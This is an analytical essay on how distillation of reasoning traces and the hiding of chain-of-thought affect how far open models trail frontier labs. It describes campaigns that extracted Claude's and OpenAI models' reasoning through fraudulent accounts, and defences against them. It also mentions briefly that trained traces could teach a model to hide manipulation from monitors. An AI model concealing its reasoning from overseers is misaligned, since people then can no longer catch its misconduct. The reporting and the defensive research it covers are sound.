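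Compute spending has kept growing since the essay came out in April. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after growth of about fourfold a year. Followers would have to increase their spending as fast to stay at a tenth of the leader's level. They can still rent chips because the leading laboratories use only part of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI thinks that share may grow much larger within a few years.

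### Telling the explanations apart

A shorter lag after 2024 could mean that post-training spreads quickly, that pretraining became cheaper, that more companies joined the race, or that the frontier sped up. All four probably contributed, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training spreads fast | Followers catch up without a new base model, and lag less in reasoning than in factual knowledge | R1 was level with o1 in maths but 17 points behind on short factual questions |
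| Cheaper pretraining | Models without reasoning training catch up faster too, on less compute | Qwen2.5-72B matched Llama 3.1 405B on a fifth of the compute |
| More entrants | The fastest follower speeds up, but the typical one doesn't | Three companies made the first open matches for o1-preview, o1 and GPT-5 |
| Faster frontier | The lag shrinks in months but not in points, in every skill | The average lag halved between the eras while the point gap changed little |

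Having more followers can greatly shorten the fastest one's lag, even if no company improves. Suppose that each follower is equally likely to take any time between 4 and 16 months to catch up. One follower takes 10 months on average, but the fastest of three takes 7 and the fastest of five takes 6. The number of companies able to afford large training runs is rising. Epoch AI extrapolates that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from one in early 2025 to about 30 by the start of 2027. Following the same few companies through both eras would remove this effect, but DeepSeek and Moonshot released few models before 2024.

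Comparing base models, which have had no post-training, would most directly separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. If followers' base models were a year behind the leaders' but their finished models were only four months behind, post-training would have to explain the difference. Leading closed laboratories rarely let outsiders use their base models, so the next best evidence comes from successive versions of an open model on the same base, such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. If such updates repeatedly match closed models that needed a larger pretraining run, that would support the view that post-training methods spread quickly. If followers stall until they have pretrained a larger model, pretraining scale still determines how quickly they catch up.

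The lag after a leader's next advance would also help distinguish the two explanations. If post-training methods spread quickly, followers should match a new training method that works on existing models within a few months at most, even with little compute. They should take longer to match an advance that comes mainly from a much larger pretraining run, unless they have again found a cheaper way to pretrain. If the explanation is a faster frontier, the lag should not depend on the kind of advance.

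## Distillation of reasoning traces

A follower that hasn't worked out how a leader trained its model can still collect that model's answers and train its own model on them. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the follower's model the student. Open experiments show that training on a teacher's answers works well, especially in mathematics. American companies and officials accuse several Chinese laboratories of doing this secretly and on a huge scale, but nobody has established how much it has shortened the lag.

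Epoch AI points out that "distillation" originally meant training a student model to match the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. Customers of a closed model generally see only the text it writes, so they have to train the student on that text.

### From the teacher's answers to a trained student

The procedure usually goes like this:

1. Collect questions, preferably hard ones whose answers a program can check.
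2. Have the teacher attempt each question, and save its reasoning trace along with its answer.
3. Throw out the attempts with wrong answers.
4. Fine-tune the student on the rest.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, so that the student also learns from its own attempts. (Some projects skip this step.)

The 800,000 or so examples from R1's third training stage show what such data look like. Where a simple rule couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare the answer with a reference. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these totals:

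| Subject | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General (writing, factual questions and so on) | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, 0.03% as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Maths and code make up 92% of the set.

Fine-tuning then adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

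L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

- x is the question.
- yₜ is token number t of the teacher's trace and answer.
- p is the probability that the student gives to that token, given the question and everything the teacher wrote before it.

A token to which the student assigned a 90% probability adds 0.11 to the loss L, while one assigned 1% adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have written something else, such as where the teacher goes back to check a step.

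One maths question in DeepSeek's set has the answer 12. A student model trained only on the question and answer could memorise them, but it would learn little about solving similar problems. The reasoning trace treats a complicated sum as the length of a path, reduces it to √(n⁴ + 289), and shows that 12 is the only positive whole number n that makes this a whole number. It also rechecks a formula that looks too simple. Each of these steps is fairly easy to predict from the ones before it, but the answer is not easy to predict from the question alone. DeepSeek notes that solutions written by people often leave out this kind of rechecking.

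Traces also help with problems the student could rarely solve alone. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the student gets each one right 80% of the time. It would solve the whole problem in about 1.2% of its attempts. During reinforcement learning, about five in six groups of 16 attempts would contain no success. If fine-tuning on good traces raised the student's accuracy to 95% per step, it would solve the problem 36% of the time. Reinforcement learning would then have plenty of successes to learn from, which is a good reason to do it after distillation.

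### What the open experiments found

DeepSeek used its examples to fine-tune Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Epoch AI lists these scores for the Qwen students, in per cent:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
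| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7B student, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, beat OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, by 11 points on AIME, a maths competition. But it trailed o1-preview by 24 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science, where even the 32B student was still behind.

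The fine-tuning itself takes very little compute. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass over the data with the 32B student needs about 8.3 × 10^20 operations. A single H100 chip could do that in under 600 hours at the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1. (This leaves out the student's pretraining and the cost of producing the traces.)

DeepSeek also tried running large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32B model instead of using distillation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project as a series of decisions, quotes DeepSeek's conclusion that this "may not even achieve the performance of distillation". *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) also reports that the distilled models did better, and that the 32B and 70B versions beat o1-mini on maths and coding.

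Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size trained before R1 came out, allows a looser comparison. It scored 50% on AIME 2024, 23 points below DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, but 65% on GPQA Diamond, three points above it. Distillation gave a large advantage in maths and apparently none in science. It also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek needed reinforcement learning to train the much larger model that produced the traces.

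Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested how few examples distillation might need. They chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, paired them with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. They also made the model reason longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. It scored 50% on AIME 2024 without this trick and 57% with it, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview. The exam has only 30 questions, so the trick added two correct answers, and the model's full lead over o1-preview was about four.

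The researchers replaced Gemini's traces with R1's in a later version, s1.1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Since January 2025, developers have been able to get full reasoning traces from an open model without going through a closed laboratory.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the 1,000-example result that the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained weights. If so, the same 1,000 examples would improve a weaker base model much less.

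Later projects have looked more closely at the choice of data. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) presents data recipes for reasoning models. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

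### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

OpenAI and Microsoft claimed soon after R1's release that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT's outputs, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). (FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington institute that wants stronger protection against Chinese technology theft.)

OpenAI repeated the charge on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters. OpenAI had also detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences, according to the Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). FDD adds that these methods involved third-party routers and unauthorised resellers.

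Eleven days later Anthropic accused three companies and put numbers on its claims. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges claimed | What it was after | Evidence described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, metadata traced to particular researchers |
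| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces a plausible reasoning trace, but not necessarily the reasoning Claude used to reach the answer. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

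Epoch AI uses Lambert's rough estimate of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. By comparison, R1's full fine-tuning set had 4.3 billion. Lambert thinks about 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's share looks much less important, especially since Claude graded answers in some of its exchanges instead of writing them. Still, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 150 times the number of examples in *s1*, so a small campaign could matter if it concentrated on the right skill.

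In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, named China in a memo about foreign distillation campaigns. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release products that seem comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House committee the same month that Google and xAI had made similar accusations. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate that American companies had had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse of their models.

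### Replies and missing evidence

DeepSeek answered part of the accusation in its paper on R1, before OpenAI sent its memo. It wrote that it had pretrained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may have learned from these answers indirectly, but DeepSeek said it hadn't deliberately added such text in the last phase of pretraining. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. These statements don't cover what DeepSeek did afterwards, and OpenAI's 2026 memo was about R1's successor.

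DeepSeek's account is plausible for R1. OpenAI showed customers only summaries of o1's traces, so there was little to copy directly, and R1-Zero's scores rose during reinforcement learning that used no worked examples. Mahmood went beyond the public evidence when he told the committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He cited DeepSeek's description of using external data, but such data need not come from a rival's model.

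Anthropic's evidence is stronger on who used the accounts than on what they gained. Anthropic lists the kinds of records it relied on and mentions that industry partners saw the same activity, but its post doesn't include the logs or any response from the three companies. It also claims that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but doesn't measure how much. Anthropic has an interest in that claim because it supports export controls on chips and argues that these campaigns strengthen the case for them.

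Engineering accounts for a lot of China's efficiency gains. Much of DeepSeek-V3's saving over Llama 3.1 405B came from using fewer parameters per token, which does not depend on a teacher model's answers. Just Security, a law and policy site, takes it as clear that the gains "did not rest on engineering alone", and that may be true.

Some outsiders have looked for signs of distillation by comparing which words and phrases each model overuses. Based on these comparisons, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, partly because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Two models could also overuse the same phrases because both companies collected the same web pages.

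The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the rival's outputs, and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do this with the actual data.

### How many months it could save

No one seems to have estimated how many months distillation takes off the lag. Epoch AI estimates that it reduces the compute needed several-fold, and Cloutier and colleagues mention it only as one reason that methods don't stay secret. But we can make two rough calculations.

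DeepSeek presented R1-Lite-Preview ten weeks after o1-preview, with almost nothing to copy. Having o1-preview's full traces from the first day could therefore have brought that first working model forward by ten weeks at most, and probably less, since collecting traces and fine-tuning on them also takes time. DeepSeek spent part of the next two months finishing a new base model and making R1 usable, and o1's traces would have helped less with that work.

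The other calculation starts from compute. If distillation lets a follower reach the same level with *s* times less compute, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then:

months saved = 12 × ln s / ln g

Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. With *g* at 4, a threefold saving in compute shortens the follower's lag by 9.5 months. If better algorithms also triple what the leader gets from each unit of compute every year, *g* is 12 and the reduction falls to 5.3 months. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that only compute holds the follower back and that the threefold saving applies to every skill.

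My guess would be... 

two months or less for a laboratory that can already do its own reasoning training, and perhaps five for one that is mainly short of compute. For comparison, Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026 was four months, so a two-month saving would mean that open models would otherwise have been six months behind. Distillation isn't necessary for a short lag, though. Google and Anthropic matched o1-preview in 4.3 and 5.4 months, presumably without relying much on OpenAI's outputs.

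### Where imitation runs out

The student's base model limits what it can learn from traces. In DeepSeek's experiment, the 7B student kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 69% on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on factual knowledge. A trace can show how to use a chemistry fact, but a few hundred thousand traces won't contain most of the chemistry a larger model learned in pretraining. Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

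Skills also transfer poorly beyond the tasks in the sample. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones, illustrate this. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are more likely to do well on particular benchmarks but less well in general.

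On long agentic tasks, a student model trained only on successful sessions has few examples of the situations its own mistakes will lead to, so it may not learn to recover from them. Epoch AI, citing Lambert, expects followers to need large-scale reinforcement learning for such tasks anyway. A teacher model can still help with that training. Anthropic describes laboratories using Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks, and DeepSeek using it to score answers.

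Overtaking the teacher is harder still, because training teaches the student to reproduce what the teacher wrote. Keeping only the teacher's correct answers can help the student do it. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt, but 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts, so a set of its correct answers can cover problems that it usually gets wrong. When DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on the filtered answers of its stage-two model, the new model scored 78.1% on AIME, up from the stage-two model's 74.0%, although the training set also included other material. To solve problems that the teacher never solves, the student has to learn from its own attempts or from another teacher.

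### Kimi K3's uneven scores

In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable 5. Based on that accusation, The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's filters left K3 weak at exploits.

The dates leave little time for Fable to have shaped K3 much. Moonshot announced K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. DeepSeek-V3's final training took about 55 days, and K3 is a much larger model, so Moonshot could hardly have used Fable's outputs before the last stages of post-training. It could have used older Claude models for longer, and Anthropic had alleged in February that it was using them.

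Another, simpler explanation is that Moonshot gave K3 little training in hacking. GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 suggest that extra post-training can greatly improve a model's exploit writing, so without it, K3 would be weak at exploits whether or not Moonshot had copied Claude.

If the filter hypothesis is right, K3 should do worse on tasks that Claude's filters block than on equally difficult tasks that they allow, and the gap should be larger than for open models whose developers didn't train on Claude's answers. The published scores aren't enough to test this, because they compare hacking with much easier or very different tasks.

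## Hiding the chain of thought

OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a full reasoning trace for every question, but OpenAI kept the trace on its servers. ChatGPT users saw a summary, while API developers saw nothing, although they paid for every hidden token. Google and Anthropic adopted similar policies in 2025. Hiding traces deprives followers of some of the best material for distillation, but they still matched o1-preview in about four months, and outsiders have since recovered some hidden traces.

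### OpenAI's reasons

In September 2024, OpenAI gave monitoring as its first reason for hiding the chain of thought. It wanted to "read the mind" of the model, for example to notice if the model was manipulating a user. This works only if the model can write freely, because training the traces to look polite and compliant might teach the model to leave out what a monitor should catch. But untrained traces may contain things OpenAI doesn't want customers to read, so it decided not to show them.

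In deciding to hide the chain of thought, OpenAI said it weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring", but it didn't rank these factors. Monitoring is a good reason to leave the traces untrained, but OpenAI could have monitored them while showing them to developers. Competitive advantage, the commercial reason, is a reason to hide them from everyone outside the company.

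OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it taught o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. This helps customers but also gives distillers some of what the trace contained.

### From full traces to empty fields

Google and Anthropic at first showed more than OpenAI did. Google had removed Gemini's raw traces from its API but left them in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, until May 2025, when it replaced them with summaries. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, while the Claude 4 models, released the same month, returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. By 2026 the policies were similar:

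| Developer | First policy for reasoning models | Policy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary in ChatGPT, nothing in the API | Summary in the API on request, sometimes only after an identity check |
| Google | Raw traces in AI Studio | Summary on request |
| Anthropic | Full trace | Summary on request, nothing by default on newer models |
| DeepSeek | Full trace | Full trace for anyone who runs the weights |

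The closed laboratories still have to let a model continue its own reasoning after an interruption, such as when an agent stops to run a program and needs the result. The server encrypts the reasoning trace and sends it to the customer's software, which can't read it. The software returns the trace unchanged with the program's result, and the server decrypts the trace so that the model can continue. Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking* document this arrangement, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes an equivalent for customers who don't store conversations on its servers.

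Anthropic has tightened access to its models' reasoning several times. On models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the summary begins with a few lines of more detailed reasoning. On Claude Mythos Preview, the summary covers the reasoning from the first token. Several newer models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and the API labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". On the newest models, the encrypted trace works only in the conversation and account that produced it.

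Open developers can't hide traces this way, because anyone running the weights can see every token. This includes the traces of OpenAI's own open model, gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the company's hosted models won't offer raw traces "for the time being".

### Controlling who can ask

Closed laboratories also restrict who may use their models and for what purposes. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms of service and its regional limits. Contract terms give a laboratory grounds to close an account, but they do little to stop a customer who uses a false name.

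In April 2025, OpenAI announced an identity check for organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models. Singh reported for Business Standard that each had to provide a government ID from a supported country, and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may also check business and tax records.

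A laboratory can also look for unusual behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* lists tools that detect suspicious traffic, attempts to draw out reasoning, and accounts acting together. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) claimed, based on early evidence, that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If a campaign of 16 million exchanges, the total Anthropic reported in February, shrank by 90%, it would still leave 1.6 million, about twice the number of examples in R1's fine-tuning set. A 99% cut would leave 160,000.

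These controls also don't cover legitimate customers' past conversations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of such conversations from third parties.

### Traces that teach less

A laboratory could instead show its traces but change them so that a student model learns less from them. *Antidistillation sampling*, a method from April 2025, does this while the teacher is writing. In simplified form, it replaces the teacher's probability for each possible next token w with:

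q(w) ∝ p(w) × e^(λd(w))

- p(w) is the teacher's original probability for the token.
- d(w) is an estimate of how much the token would harm a student's training, calculated with a small stand-in for the student.
- λ (lambda) sets the strength of the effect.
- ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the teacher gives one sensible word a probability of 60%, another 39.9% and a nonsense token 0.1%. If λd is 0 for the first and 1 for the other two, the probabilities become about 36%, 64% and 0.2%. The second word is now the most likely, but the teacher still almost never produces the nonsense token.

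A larger λ gives more protection but makes the teacher's answers worse, so *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) compares students whose teachers were equally accurate. On both datasets tested, students learned significantly less from the altered traces than from ordinarily sampled ones. The method therefore protects better than making the teacher's writing more random, which also lowers accuracy.

Besides reducing accuracy, this method can also garble the trace. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows an example that mixes languages and contains malformed fragments. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) finds repetition and broken syntax in traces from earlier defences. To keep the trace readable, it proposes removing a few key steps whose content appears elsewhere in the trace.

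Other methods edit the trace after the teacher has finished, without changing the answer. In *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), a small model reduces the trace to a diagram of its main steps. The method then makes the diagram coarser, and the teacher turns the result back into deliberately more complicated text. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) aims to keep the trace useful to human readers and reports weaker results for student models of up to 32 billion parameters.

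*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also tests what happens if the student gets no trace at all. These are the students' scores on two sets of maths problems, in per cent:

| Test | Student | Clean traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2, 1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2, 3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
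| GSM8K | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| MATH | Llama 3.2, 1B | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| MATH | Llama 3.2, 3B | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

These results suggest that hiding the trace removes most of what a student can learn, but they probably exaggerate how much hiding traces hurts a follower. A student trained on bare answers learns to answer immediately, which lowers its score even on problems it could have worked out step by step. Real customers usually get an explanation along with the answer, and a serious follower would continue with reinforcement learning, which could restore step-by-step reasoning. The students here are also tiny compared with DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models.

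### Did hiding traces lengthen the lag?

No published study seems to isolate how hiding reasoning traces affected the lag. The best-known evidence that the effect was small is that R1 came out soon after o1-preview, though full traces might still have saved DeepSeek up to ten weeks.

o1's reasoning may also have been useful to rivals despite being hidden. Gruber (2024) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI researchers believed some competitors were using o1 to generate training data. The report relied on one unnamed source and didn't identify the competitors.

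Followers also had substitutes for the hidden traces. A summary is meant to preserve a trace's main ideas, so followers can always learn something from a good one. They could also use R1's open traces without breaking any closed laboratory's rules. OpenAI told Congress in February 2026 that Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting traces to pipelines that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and preference training, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Those pipelines may depend much less on seeing the teacher model's exact reasoning.

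The evidence over time is mixed. The open lag on the ECI grew by about two months in the second half of 2025, soon after Google and Anthropic switched to summaries, which fits the theory that hiding traces slowed followers. But by September 2026 the lag had fallen below its mid-2025 level, even though all three laboratories were still hiding their traces.

Despite these policies, researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions reported in August 2026 that they could recover hidden reasoning from leading closed models. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*, they had warned the companies, which changed their APIs in response. The researchers also found that for certain prompts, Kimi K3's outputs closely resembled hidden traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautioned that this resemblance "cannot causally establish distillation".

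The following month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an organised attempt, under way by early July, to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts on average, compared with 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards. If the 54.0% figure is typical of earlier models, the record up to autumn 2026 mostly shows what happens when reasoning traces are poorly hidden.

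### Why it may matter more for later models

OpenAI's report also describes the closest thing to a direct test. OpenAI trained copies of the same pretrained student either on what customers can normally see (final answers, summaries and the model's use of tools) or on that material plus the teacher's exact traces. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the students with exact traces did better on cyber tasks after fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the maths experiments because the comparison group had summaries as well as answers. But OpenAI ran the study itself and used it to justify hiding traces, and we can't infer from a difference in capability how many months a follower would lose.

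The effect of hiding the chain of thought could well grow. A follower can easily generate and check its own traces for maths problems. This is harder for tasks that take hours to run or need an expert to judge, so a good trace from a closed model would save more work on those tasks. Traces from open models are also a poorer substitute at the frontier, because those models are several months behind.

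However, customers can see an agent's commands and files, and on long tasks these may contain much of what a student model needs. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, raises a more basic doubt. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* cites experiments in which models trained on false traces with correct answers learned as well as models trained on carefully chosen traces. This result is hard to reconcile with the large losses from rewritten traces, unless a trace's value depends on how easy it is to imitate rather than whether its reasoning is right.

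It is too early to see the effect of the stronger defences of autumn 2026. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 23 days after Anthropic announced its improvements, so most of the model's training must have been completed before then.

### The cost to developers and researchers

Developers who build on a model use its trace to find out why something went wrong. When Google removed Gemini's raw traces from AI Studio, some complained that they now had to guess. In the forum thread *Massive Regression*, Google's product lead, Logan Kilpatrick, accepted that developers had a good case for getting the traces back. He defended summaries in the consumer app, where very few people read the reasoning, but said he could imagine raw traces becoming "a critical requirement" as models do more of their work while reasoning. According to its 2026 documentation, Google still offers developers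 only summaries.

Customers also can't check what they are paying for. In one example from OpenAI's documentation, a response uses 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are hidden reasoning, so the customer sees 14% of the output they are billed for. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the logs of his coding sessions to read the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character encrypted string but no text.

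Hiding the trace can cause worse problems for agents than wasted time. O'Shei argues that the trace often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, so without it a bad process runs longer before anyone notices. Some newer Claude models write a short progress update before using a tool, which helps, but Anthropic returns only a summary of that too.

Kambhampati thinks developers may be losing less than they believe. He points out that R1 writes 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem, and doubts that such text reliably shows how the model reached its answer. Outside researchers want to study whether it does, but hidden traces make this harder because a summary written by a second model can remove the contradictions and odd wording they would look for. OpenAI's argument about monitoring therefore applies mainly to OpenAI, because only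 it can read the original traces. Researchers can study R1 or gpt-oss instead, but their findings may not hold for newer closed models trained in other ways.
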